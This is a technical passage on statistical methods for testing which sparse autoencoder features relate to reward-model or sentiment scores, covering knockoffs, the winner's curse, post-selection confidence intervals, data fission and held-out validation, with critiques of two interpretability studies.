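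### How knockoffs work

Model-X knockoffs test the conditional null for every feature at once by comparing each feature with a synthetic decoy. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, assume that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features, $X$, but make no assumption about how the outcome depends on $X$.

The researcher must construct the decoys $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_m$ without looking at the score. Exchanging any set $S$ of features with their own decoys must also leave the joint distribution of all $2m$ variables unchanged:

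$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X)$$

This condition, exchangeability, requires the decoy for the year feature to correlate with citations at 0.7, as the real feature does. A shuffled copy of the year feature would not correlate with citations, so the real feature would look better than the copy even though the reward model does not use years.

If the features follow a multivariate bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a computer can draw valid decoys from

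$$\tilde X \mid X \sim \mathcal{N}\big((I - D\Sigma^{-1})X,\; 2D - D\Sigma^{-1}D\big)$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $s_j$. If every feature has variance 1, feature $j$ correlates with its own decoy at $1 - s_j$, and with any other feature's decoy exactly as it does with that other feature. A larger $s_j$ makes it easier to tell a feature from its decoy. The simplest construction gives every feature the same value, $s = \min(2\lambda_{\min}, 1)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and is close to zero when the features nearly determine one another. With only the citation and year features, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.3, so $s$ is 0.6 and each feature correlates with its own decoy at 0.4.

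The researcher then regresses the score on all $2m$ columns together, usually with the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. The statistic for feature $j$ compares its coefficient with that of its decoy:

$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde b_j|$$

Other importance measures also work, as long as swapping a feature with its decoy flips the sign of $W_j$. For example, a random forest could detect the French features, which a plain linear regression would miss.

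If feature $j$ is null, exchanging it with its decoy leaves the joint distribution of the data, including the score, unchanged but reverses the sign of $W_j$, so $W_j$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The same argument works for any set of null features, so given the sizes of the $W$ values, the signs of the null ones behave like independent fair coin tosses. Features that matter tend to have positive $W$ values.

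The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features with a $W$ of $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number with a $W$ of $-t$ or lower. The knockoff+ rule finds the smallest positive threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

and keeps every feature whose $W$ is at least that large. This controls the FDR at $q$ for any sample size and any correlation between the features, which BH cannot guarantee. The proof requires the correct feature distribution and independent rows of data.

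### At least ten features or none

The numerator in the rule is at least 1, so at $q = 0.1$ the denominator must be at least 10. Knockoff+ therefore selects either no features or at least 10. If one feature has a $W$ of $-t$ or lower, at least 20 must have a $W$ of $t$ or higher for $t$ to satisfy the rule.

This is awkward if a reward model depends on only a few features. Suppose it depends on six, and they have the six largest $W$ values. The rule will return them only if it also returns some null features, most likely because the next four largest values in absolute size are all positive. The chance of that is 1 in 16, and 40% of the list would then be false discoveries. Otherwise, the rule will almost always return nothing, even though the six signals are clear.

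*Choosing the nominal level post-hoc* (2025) describes this minimum as a drawback in medical studies where few variables matter. A higher $q$ lowers the minimum, so Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, chose a target of 0.3 for their real datasets, which allows lists as short as four features.

### Testing a single feature

The conditional randomization test, also from Candès and colleagues, gives an ordinary p-value for one feature and has no minimum number of hits. To test the year feature, the researcher replaces its column with values drawn from its distribution given all the other features, so the new column still correlates with citations. The researcher then recomputes a statistic, such as the size of the feature's lasso coefficient, and repeats both steps many times. The p-value formula is the same as in the comparison with randomised networks, with redrawn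 columns in place of randomised copies.

Shuffling scores among responses of equal length is a close relative of this test, with length as the only variable held fixed.

For a feature chosen in advance, 999 repetitions are enough to reach a p-value of 0.001. Testing a whole dictionary takes far more computation. For BH at 10% to return 100 hits from 16,384 features, each feature needs roughly 1,600 repetitions, or about 27 million regressions in total. In a simulation with 400 observations and 600 features, Candès and colleagues found that the randomization test had more power than knockoffs but took about three years of computing time, compared with six hours for knockoffs. It is sensible to screen with knockoffs and run the randomization test only on a few features chosen in advance.

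### Enkhbayar's 129 sentiment features

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to SAE features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, using the sentiment of film reviews as the outcome instead of reward. The features came from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the data were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative.

From the dictionary's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, because estimating the covariance matrix reliably requires more sentences than features. This step did not use the labels, so it does not bias the test. Enkhbayar then drew Gaussian decoys, fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the 1,024 columns, and applied knockoff+ at $q = 0.1$. The $W$ values ranged from −0.445 to 1.553, and 129 features passed the threshold of 0.158.

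With 129 selected features, the rule requires $(1 + N)/129 \le 0.1$, where $N$ is the number of features with a $W$ of −0.158 or lower, so $N$ is at most 11. Because the rule picks the lowest threshold that works, the next value below 0.158 in absolute size must belong to a negative $W$ that pushes the ratio above 0.1. That requires $N$ to be at least 11. Barring ties, then, exactly 11 features had a $W$ of −0.158 or lower, and the estimated number of false selections is about 12 of the 129.

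FDR control limits the average share of false positives over repeated studies, not the share in one list. It therefore does not support the claim that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report.

### What the 129 features do not establish

The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The second claim does not follow, because a feature can also miss the threshold if its effect is too small to detect in 4,096 sentences. The paper's data suggest that more than 25% of the features matter. Of the 512 values of $W$, 332 are positive and 180 are not. If the decoys are valid, null features should split about evenly, so the surplus of 152, give or take about 20, is a minimum estimate of the number of features that are not null, or about 30% of the total.

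The conditional null can be true for a feature that carries plenty of information about sentiment, if another feature carries the same information. Some unselected features may therefore be copies of informative ones, although the paper describes unselected features as noise or spurious correlations.

Each selected feature is also a conditional hit only relative to the 511 others in the test. The test left out the other 32,256 features in the dictionary, and a selected feature may have passed because it correlates with one of them. For example, the year feature would be a conditional hit in any test that left out the citation feature.

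Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative $W$ values as marking "misleading" features that capture spurious relationships. But about half of all null features should have negative values by construction, and the rule uses them to estimate the number of false hits. The lowest value among the 180 features at or below zero, −0.445, means only that the decoy got the larger coefficient in this draw.

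Two effect sizes in the paper compare groups that the threshold itself created, so they can be large without any signal. The selected features have an average $W$ 5.4 times the average absolute $W$ of the rest, and the standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's $d$) is 1.79. Splitting off the top quarter of 512 random draws from a normal distribution would give a ratio of about 2.0 and a $d$ of about 2.7. The paper's higher ratio therefore reflects an unusually long tail of large positive values, but its $d$ of 1.79 is not evidence of signal.

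The paper measures prediction only on the training data, where it reports an accuracy of 77.4%. A figure caption attributes this accuracy to a classifier that uses only the 129 selected features, while the main text attributes it to the regression on all 512 features and their decoys. The difference matters because an ordinary least-squares classifier fitted to random labels would get about 57% of its training examples right with 129 columns, but about 72% with 1,024. The lasso penalty would lower these figures somewhat. Accuracy on new sentences would have shown how much of the 77.4% was due to overfitting.

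Finally, the decoys are random, and all the results come from one seed, so a different seed could produce a different list. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) addresses this by converting the results of many runs into e-values and averaging each feature's e-values across runs. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most about 1 for null features. In Enkhbayar's run, each selected feature would get an e-value of 512/12, or about 42.7, and every other feature would get zero. A version of BH for e-values then turns the averages into a single list with the same FDR guarantee. In the 2022 paper's experiments, this kept the power of the original method and made the results vary less between runs.

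### Gaussian decoys for features that are mostly zero

SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. Latent 26371, which has the third-highest $W$ in Enkhbayar's study, is active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian decoy for it would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so exchangeability fails. The finite-sample guarantee Enkhbayar claims therefore does not apply, although the FDR could still be close to 10%.

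Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, proved a limit on how much a wrong feature distribution can raise the FDR:

$$\text{FDR} \le \min_{\epsilon \ge 0}\left\{q\,e^{\epsilon} + P\Big(\max_{j \text{ null}} \widehat{\text{KL}}_j > \epsilon\Big)\right\}$$

Here $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ measures how well the data can distinguish feature $j$ from its decoy, summed over all rows. If there is a 99% probability that it stays below 0.1 for every null feature, the FDR at $q = 0.1$ is at most about 12%. This is a strict requirement with 4,096 sentences, because the average discrepancy per sentence must be tiny. The theorem also assumes that the true and assumed distributions can take the same values. For a feature with a spike at zero and a Gaussian decoy, the discrepancy would be infinite and the bound useless. *ARK* (2023) replaces this measure with one based on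 how closely approximate decoys can match perfect ones, and its conditions can be much easier to meet when few features matter.

Experiments with non-Gaussian features have had mixed results. Gimenez and colleagues drew 30 features from a mixture of three Gaussian clusters. Ten features affected the outcome, and ten others were only correlated with those. At a target FDR of 0.2, decoys from a single Gaussian gave an actual FDR of 0.56, because the single Gaussian missed the correlations within each cluster. Decoys from a three-cluster model gave 0.18. The single Gaussian's failure is worrying for SAE features, since texts also come in clusters, such as recipes, code and legal advice.

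By contrast, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, used Gaussian decoys for HIV mutations, which are categorical, and the FDR was near or below the target of 0.2 in almost all cases. They also proved that Gaussian decoys control the FDR in large samples if the statistic $W$ depends only on means and covariances. The proof covers differences between marginal correlations, but not the penalised logistic regression that Enkhbayar used.

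*When knockoffs fail* (Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2024) offers a direct check. The researcher trains a classifier to distinguish the original table of features and decoys from a copy with some features and their decoys swapped. If exchangeability holds, the classifier cannot do better than guessing. For latent 26371, it could detect the swap just by looking for exact zeros. In simulations and partly simulated brain scans, Blain and colleagues found that Gaussian decoys often failed this check when features were strongly dependent, and that these failures came with too many false hits. Decoys built by predicting each feature from all the others restored error control.

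A researcher can also train a neural network to generate the decoys, as in *Deep Knockoffs* (2018). This takes a lot of data, but the researcher can get activations for millions of texts just by running the model.

Researchers could measure the problem directly by keeping the real SAE activations, generating an outcome that depends on a known set of them, running the whole procedure and counting the false hits. Candès and colleagues ran this kind of simulation with real genetic data, and Gaussian decoys kept the FDR under control even though the features take only the values 0, 1 and 2. Enkhbayar's paper has no such test, so it is hard to say whether the false share of the 129 features is closer to 10% or 50%.

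### Near-duplicate features

Near-duplicates make a feature hard to distinguish from its decoy. If two URL features correlate at 0.99, $\lambda_{\min}$ is at most 0.01 and $s$ is at most 0.02, so each feature correlates with its own decoy at 0.98 or more. Enkhbayar used the simplest construction, in which every feature shares the same $s$, so a single pair of near-duplicates weakens the test for the entire dictionary. The paper does not give the value of $s$, and the formula guarantees only that it is at least 0.004. A small $s$ would be another reason for real features to go unselected.

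More elaborate constructions allow a different $s_j$ for each feature, which protects the rest of the dictionary but does not help the two URL features. *Group knockoffs*, from *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016), change the hypothesis instead. The researcher sorts the features into groups of near-duplicates and tests, for each group $G$,

$$H_G: R \perp X_G \mid X_{-G}$$

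where $R$ is the score and $X_{-G}$ contains all features outside the group. Exchangeability now has to hold only when whole groups trade places with their decoys. If the URL features are unrelated to the rest of the dictionary, their decoys can be completely independent of them, and the correlation drops from 0.98 to zero. In simulations in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (2020), the power of group knockoffs improved further when the decoys made each feature as hard as possible to reconstruct from the other variables.

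Testing features as a group can show only that at least one of them adds information, not which one. This seems fine for URLs, because the researcher wants to know whether URLs affect the score and cares much less about which of two nearly identical features is responsible. In a study of Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues similarly clustered 377,749 genetic variants by correlation, tested one representative of each cluster, and reported discoveries about clusters.

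### A version for reward scores

The method is easy to adapt to a continuous score because the lasso can use linear regression instead of logistic regression, and the guarantee does not depend on the form of the relationship between the features and the score.

Having several responses to the same prompt causes a bigger problem. A tax law feature has nearly the same activation in all ten answers to a tax question, but its decoy's values will vary between answers if they are drawn separately for each one. Raw scores for the same prompt also share an offset. A null tax feature can therefore match these offsets by chance better than its decoy can, which makes a positive $W$ more likely than a negative one. The procedure assumes both signs are equally likely for a null feature, so it underestimates the number of false hits.

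The simplest fix is to use one pair of responses per prompt, in random order. The researcher subtracts one response's activations and score from the other's, then builds decoys for the differences in activation. The rows are independent if the prompts are, and the offsets cancel. The differences can be negative, which suits Gaussian decoys better, but most will still be zero because most features fire in neither response. Using all 45 pairs from ten responses would make the rows dependent again.

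To gain statistical power, a researcher might keep only the pairs with the largest score gaps, as Riggs and Brinkmann did. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) proves that decoys built for the general population remain valid when a study selects patients by disease status. The same reasoning applies to selection by score gap, so the researcher can fit the decoys to random pairs and use them on the selected ones.

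Researchers also don't need to cut the dictionary to 512 features. The covariance matrix for 16,384 features has about 134 million distinct entries, but estimating it requires no scores, and collecting activations from millions of texts takes little compute.

The conditional null is less informative for a reward model than for film reviews. For a dictionary right before the reward head, the null is true only if the feature's direction contributes exactly nothing to the score, which almost never happens, so the researcher would still have to set a minimum effect, as with marginal tests. For a dictionary in a middle layer, the SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the hidden state, and a feature can pass the test because it correlates with something in the missing part that the reward model uses.

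## Estimating an effect after selecting the feature

Even when a feature passes every test described so far and its effect is real, the estimated size of that effect can be much too large. Screening keeps features with large estimates, and an estimate can be large because the effect is large or because sampling error inflated it. A researcher who reports the same estimate used to select the feature therefore tends to overstate its effect.

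Suppose a feature's true correlation with the score is 0.095. With 1,000 independent responses, the standard error is about 0.032, so the true effect is 3 standard errors (a standardised effect of 3). The estimate $Z$ varies between samples along a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The screen reports the feature only if $Z$ exceeds 4, which is about the largest value that chance produces among 16,384 unrelated features. That happens in 16% of samples, and the average estimate in those samples is

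$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z > 4] = 3 + \frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} = 3 + \frac{0.242}{0.159} \approx 4.5$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. The average reported correlation is therefore 0.143, about 50% too high. No report of this feature can be accurate, because the screen discards every estimate below 4.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. It is worst for weak effects:

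| True effect | Chance of being reported | Average reported effect | How often the usual 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4.4 | 0% |
| 3 | 16% | 4.5 | 84% |
| 4 | 50% | 4.8 | 95% |
| 5 | 84% | 5.3 | 97% |
| 6 | 98% | 6.1 | 97% |

The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It can never contain a true effect of 2, because the lowest estimate that passes gives an interval starting at 2.04. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the relative exaggeration falls as power rises, and that the usual interval contains the true effect too rarely when power is below 50%.

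Correcting for multiple tests makes the exaggeration worse. A Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features raises the threshold to 4.67 and the feature's average reported effect to 5.1. Collecting more data greatly reduces the exaggeration. With 4,000 responses, the true standardised effect is 6, and the average reported effect is only 3% too high even with the Bonferroni threshold.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

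Brain imaging researchers argued publicly about this in 2009. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, and many studies looked for voxels whose activity correlated with a personality trait. Vul, Harris and colleagues noticed in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009) that many of the published correlations were implausibly high. Measurements of brain activity and personality are both noisy, so even a perfect underlying relationship should have produced a correlation of only about 0.75, yet studies reported 0.88 and 0.96.

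Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and received replies for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels, and showed that this procedure produces very high correlations from pure noise. They also searched 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days and found a set that had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature at an Alaskan weather station.

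In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues use the term "double dipping" for using the same data to select something and then analyse it. This invalidates the analysis unless the reported statistic is independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, but did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

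In one demonstration, they selected voxels using all the data, then tried to decode from those voxels which task a person was doing and what kind of object the person was looking at. Accuracy was above 90% for both, and just as high when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels properly, accuracy on the real scans fell to chance for the task. For the object it fell only to about 75%, which was still significant, so the first analysis had hidden which of the two effects was real.

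In another demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They selected its voxels by comparing A with D, using a proper familywise correction, and then compared A with B in the selected voxels. Testing at the 5% level, they found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations, although there was none. The correction had covered only the selection step.

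Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The calculation for the reward feature supports this. Reusing the data exaggerates the effect, but by how much depends on statistical power, and with 4,000 responses there is hardly any exaggeration.

But combining selected features makes the problem much larger. If a researcher searches 16,384 independent features that are all unrelated to the score and keeps the 20 with the strongest correlations in 1,000 responses, those correlations average about 0.11 in absolute value. If the researcher then flips the sign of the negatively correlated features and averages all 20, the result correlates with the score at about 0.45. This average would explain about a fifth of the variance in the score for these responses, but none of it for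 new responses.

### A silhouette of 0.79

Nagilla and colleagues ran into this problem with solutions from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes many answers and each receives a reward, here between −1 and 3. They took 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 and 1,000 with at most 0.5, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations these solutions produced in layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B.

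The researchers kept only the features with an individual silhouette above 0.1 and projected them onto a plane with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data so that neighbouring points stay together. This raised the silhouette from 0.005 to 0.79. It is double dipping, because they used the same 2,000 solutions to choose the features and to calculate the 0.79. They acknowledge that the selection step produced the jump.

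It also tests whether the separation is related to reasoning at all. A classifier that uses only word counts, weighted towards rarer words, reached an AUC of 0.84 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that uses only length and whether the solution has a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer reached 0.70. Among high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of low-reward ones, and all closed their reasoning section, compared with 83%. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether a solution is finished.

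The selection error and the confound need different remedies. Recomputing the silhouette on new solutions would remove the selection error, but the confound would remain because finished answers would earn higher rewards there too. Comparing only finished, boxed solutions of similar length would reduce the confound, though this alone would not correct the selection error. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) uses "circular" to mean presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery, a fault closer to the confound. Calling a detector of finished answers a "reasoning feature" would be circular in this sense.

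Completeness probably explains less than the paper suggests. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20, so it is compatible with guessing. The box alone can give an AUC of only 0.65, because most low-reward solutions have one too. When the researchers removed digits and answer-formatting words from the text, the word-count classifier still reached 0.83. The two classes evidently have other differences in wording, perhaps because they contain different kinds of problems.

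The size of the selection error is also unclear. If a feature's activations follow a bell curve, a silhouette of 0.1 requires the class averages to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. With 1,000 independent solutions per class, that difference is 18 standard errors, so sampling error alone would almost never get a feature past the cut-off. If selection and UMAP were enough to produce tight clusters, they should also have done so in the control with the general-purpose Llama Scope dictionary. There, the best single feature had a silhouette of 0.059, and the 50 most class-dependent features reached only 0.02 after UMAP.

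The result therefore depends on having trained the SAE on these solutions. Nagilla and colleagues attribute the 0.79 to fitting the sample. But an SAE trained on maths solutions may also have learned features for finished answers that a general dictionary lacks, and those would work on new solutions. Nagilla and colleagues did not test the selected features on new solutions.

### P-values conditional on selection

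Conditional inference corrects an estimate by comparing it only with other estimates that would have passed the screen. Suppose the feature with a true effect of 3 gets an estimate of 4.5. The usual two-sided p-value is 0.000007. If the screen keeps estimates beyond 4 in either direction, the conditional p-value is

$$\frac{P(|Z| > 4.5)}{P(|Z| > 4)} = \frac{0.0000068}{0.0000633} \approx 0.11$$

so about one in nine unrelated features that pass the screen would have an estimate this far from zero.

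A confidence interval needs the distribution of the estimate for other true effects $\mu$ as well. After selection it is a truncated normal, a bell curve with the excluded values cut off. For an estimate $x$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ that can only fall between $a$ and $b$, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, give the probability of a value of at most $x$ as

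$$F_\mu(x) = \frac{\Phi\big(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\big) - \Phi\big(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\big)}{\Phi\big(\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}\big) - \Phi\big(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\big)}$$

The 95% interval runs from the $\mu$ for which this probability is 0.975 to the $\mu$ for which it is 0.025. With $a = 4$ and no upper limit, the interval for an estimate of 4.5 is −3.0 to 6.3. This interval conditions on the estimate being positive as well as on its passing. A version of the formula for two separate ranges also allows for estimates below −4 and gives −0.1 to 6.3. The usual interval is 2.5 to 6.5. The most likely value of the true effect, given that the feature passed, is 2.9.

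Conditional intervals are widest for features that barely pass selection. For an estimate of 4.1, the interval that conditions on the sign is −33 to 5.1. With 1,000 responses, −33 corresponds to a correlation below −1, which is impossible. For an estimate of 6, the interval is 3.6 to 8.0, close to the usual 4.0 to 8.0.

Lee and colleagues worked this out for features that the lasso selects. The lasso chooses the same features with the same signs whenever the list of scores $y$ satisfies a set of linear inequalities, $Ay \le b$. If the researcher holds fixed the part of the data that is independent of the estimate, these inequalities reduce to a lower and an upper limit on the estimate, and the formula above applies. Conditioning on the selected features without their signs gives narrower intervals, but with 20 features it requires checking all 1,048,576 combinations of signs.

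The method assumes that the activations are fixed and that the errors in the scores are normally distributed with known variance. The variance is hard to estimate when there are more features than responses, though under certain conditions an overestimate only makes the intervals too wide. When scores share a prompt, the researcher also needs their covariances, but can avoid this by using one pair of responses per prompt.

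In the paper's example, the lasso selected four predictors of diabetes progression. Conditional intervals for the strong effects were almost as narrow as the usual ones. Splitting the data, with predictors chosen on one half and effects estimated on the other, made intervals about 1.41 times as wide. One predictor, a blood measurement, was significant before the correction for selection but not after.

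Taking the top 20 features by correlation also amounts to a set of linear inequalities, because each of the 20 must correlate with the score at least as strongly as every feature left out. *Exact Post Model Selection Inference for Marginal Screening* (2014) derives exact intervals for this rule, and *Selective sampling after solving a convex problem* (2016) extends it to a version that adds noise during selection. *Selective Inference via Marginal Screening for High Dimensional Classification* (2019) treats the corresponding problem for labels such as high and low reward. If the features are uncorrelated, the cut-off is the correlation of the feature ranked 21st. The last few features on the list will usually have correlations close to the cut-off, and therefore very wide intervals.

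### Intervals that allow any choice

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, make no attempt to model how the researcher chose. They widen every interval enough that all possible intervals are correct at once with 95% probability, so the chosen ones must be correct too. Each interval becomes the estimate plus or minus $K$ standard errors, where $K$ is the smallest number for which

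$$P\Big(\max_{M}\,\max_{j \in M} |t_{j \cdot M}| \le K\Big) \ge 0.95$$

Here $M$ ranges over all the regressions the researcher could have run, and $t_{j \cdot M}$ is the error in the coefficient of feature $j$ in regression $M$, measured in standard errors. None of the regressions has to be a correct model of the score, but the method assumes fixed activations, normal errors of equal variance, and a variance estimate independent of the coefficients.

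A feature's coefficient depends on which other features are in the regression, so 20 features give 10,485,760 coefficients. Simulating $K$ is practical only up to about 20 features. The problem is easier if the researcher commits in advance to small regressions. With one feature per regression, the Bonferroni $K$ for 16,384 features is 4.67, and the interval for the estimate of 4.5 is −0.2 to 9.2. With up to five features per regression, the Bonferroni $K$ is about 9.6.

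These intervals remain valid even if someone picks a feature because its label is interesting, or changes their mind after seeing the results. They are wider but still centred on 4.5, so they don't correct the exaggerated estimate.

### The false coverage rate

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False Discovery Rate-Adjusted Multiple Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, proposed a looser target, the false coverage rate (FCR). It is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true value, with a study that reports no intervals counting as zero. To keep it at or below $q$ after selecting $R$ of $m$ features, the researcher gives each selected feature an ordinary interval with confidence level

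$$1 - \frac{qR}{m}$$

This works for simple selection rules, such as applying a threshold or taking the top 20, if the estimates are independent or have the kind of positive dependence that BH also allows. Estimates for SAE features do not satisfy either condition exactly.

Suppose 200 of the 16,384 features have a true effect of 3 and the rest have none. About 33 features pass the threshold of 4, including one with no true effect. With $q = 0.05$, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.99%, so it extends 3.89 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval for the estimate of 4.5 is then 0.6 to 8.4.

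On average, about 3% of the reported intervals miss the true effect, which is below 5%. But nearly all the misses are for unrelated features. Their intervals always miss, because their true effect is zero and an estimate beyond 4 with a margin of 3.89 gives an interval that excludes zero. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) describes a similar imbalance, in which FCR intervals are correct too rarely for the highest-ranked parameters and more often than necessary for the rest.

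Lee and colleagues prove that conditional intervals also control the FCR. Simultaneous intervals control it too, but *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) notes that controlling the FCR does not guarantee simultaneous coverage. *TwinPoSI* (2026), which presents a method for regression coefficients, lists simultaneous coverage, conditional coverage and the FCR as alternative standards.

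A variant called e-BY, explained in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), controls the FCR even when the selection rule is unknown. Its intervals are wider because they are built from e-values. For 20 features selected from 16,384, the margin is at best about 4.56 standard errors, only slightly smaller than the 4.67 needed for all 16,384 intervals to be correct at once. For 12 or fewer selected features, the simultaneous intervals are both narrower and safer.

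### Splitting each score with noise

Data fission, from Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, divides the information in every data point between selection and estimation. If $X$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the researcher draws random noise $Z$ with the same variance and forms

$$f = X + \tau Z, \qquad g = X - \frac{Z}{\tau}$$

These two noisy copies have the same mean as $X$ and are independent of each other. The researcher selects features with $f$ by any method, including looking at plots or asking an expert, and then estimates their effects with $g$. A larger $\tau$ leaves less information for selection and more for estimation.

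The researcher would add the noise to the reward model's scores and recompute every feature's correlation with each noisy copy. With $\tau = 1$, the feature's standardised effect in each copy is $3/\sqrt{2}$, or 2.1. The feature then passes a threshold of 4 only 3% of the time, down from 16%. When it does pass, the estimate from the other copy is right on average, with a 95% margin of 2.8 original standard errors. Splitting 1,000 responses into two halves gives the same precision.

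Leiner and colleagues see an advantage for fission over splitting when a few data points matter a lot. If an SAE feature fires on only four responses, splitting might put all four in one half, whereas fission uses all of them both to select the feature and to estimate its effect. But four scores are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. Since scoring more responses is easy, fission makes most sense when the set of responses is fixed.

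The method's weak point is that the researcher has to assume a value for the noise variance. The covariance of $f$ and $g$ is the true variance minus the assumed one, so a wrong value makes the copies dependent and brings back part of the winner's curse. If the assumed variance is 20% too low and $\tau$ is 1, the second estimate averages about 3.3 instead of 3. A reward model also always gives the same text the same score, so the researcher has to treat the variation in scores between responses as noise.

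Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, describe data thinning, a method they developed for splitting data into independent parts. It works for many distributions besides the normal and the Poisson, but the researcher still has to know the distribution. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) points out that splitting normal data requires knowing the variance, and splitting negative binomial data requires knowing a similar parameter. SAE activations are mostly zeros and follow no standard distribution, so the scores are easier to split than the activations.

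### When a person or a language model chooses

| Method | 95% interval when the estimate is 4.5 | Top 20 by correlation | Choice after reading examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 2.5 to 6.5 | Invalid | Invalid |
| Conditional on passing 4 in either direction | −0.1 to 6.3 | Valid with the inequalities for that rule | Only if the choice ignores the scores |
| Simultaneous, one feature at a time | −0.2 to 9.2 | Valid | Valid |
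| FCR, 33 hits | 0.6 to 8.4 | Valid under independence or suitable positive dependence | Needs e-BY or another version for unknown rules |
| Fission, $\tau = 1$ | Second estimate ± 2.8 | Valid if the ranking uses only $f$ | Valid if the chooser sees only $f$ |

Conditional intervals generally fail after an informal choice because nobody can write down the inequalities that describe it. But if a language model picks five of the top 20 features from their activating texts alone, its choice does not depend on the scores once the top 20 are known, so the intervals for the top 20 still hold. They fail if someone also shows the model the scores or uses the scores to choose the texts.

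Hiding the scores may not be enough, because a reward model's score depends only on the text, and a capable language model that reads the responses can probably predict many of the scores. This would undermine fission too, because the language model would have more information about the scores than $f$ contains. Simultaneous intervals avoid the problem as long as the 16,384 features include every feature the language model could have chosen.

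It is unclear whether any interpretability paper has used these methods. Nagilla and colleagues did not apply any of them to their silhouette of 0.79. The truncated normal would not fit, because a silhouette computed after UMAP is not a weighted sum of the labels. A form of fission for yes-or-no data, also from Leiner and colleagues, would suit the silhouette better. The researchers would flip each high-reward or low-reward label with probability 0.2, select features with the flipped labels, and compute the silhouette with the true labels.

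If the features had nothing to do with reward, each true label would match its flipped version with probability 0.8. This is a close approximation because each class has exactly 1,000 solutions. Using this probability, the researchers could generate thousands of sets of labels from the flipped ones and compare their silhouettes with the real one. If the real silhouette were far higher than the others, that would show that selection had not produced all of the separation, though finished answers might still have produced it.

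## Confirming hits on held-out data

The methods in the previous section correct for selection when the researcher has only one set of responses. With a second set, it is simpler to choose the features on the first and test them on the second. A feature chosen by luck on the first set has no advantage on the second, even if a person chose it for reasons nobody wrote down. Ordinary p-values from the second set are therefore valid, as long as the researcher corrects for the number of features tested.

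### What to keep apart

The researcher should split the data by prompt, not by response. Suppose a dataset has ten responses per prompt, the feature and the score both have an intraclass correlation of 0.7, and five of each prompt's responses go into each half. Across features unrelated to the score, the chance correlations in one half then correlate at about 0.83 with those in the other. If 100 unrelated features are shortlisted in the first half, about 6 of them will pass a test at p < 0.0005 in the second, even with standard errors that allow for clustering. If all of a prompt's responses go into the same half, the expected number is 0.05. Near-copies of a prompt and separate turns of one conversation should also stay in the same half.

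Several other steps can leak information from the test prompts:

| Step that uses the test prompts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE | Features can fit quirks of those responses |
| Screening | The luck that put a feature on the list also helps it pass |
| Choosing a layer, pooling rule or cut-off | The researcher keeps whichever option suits the test data |
| Writing a label | The label may describe those texts and no others |
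| Choosing between labels | The best label's accuracy is partly luck |

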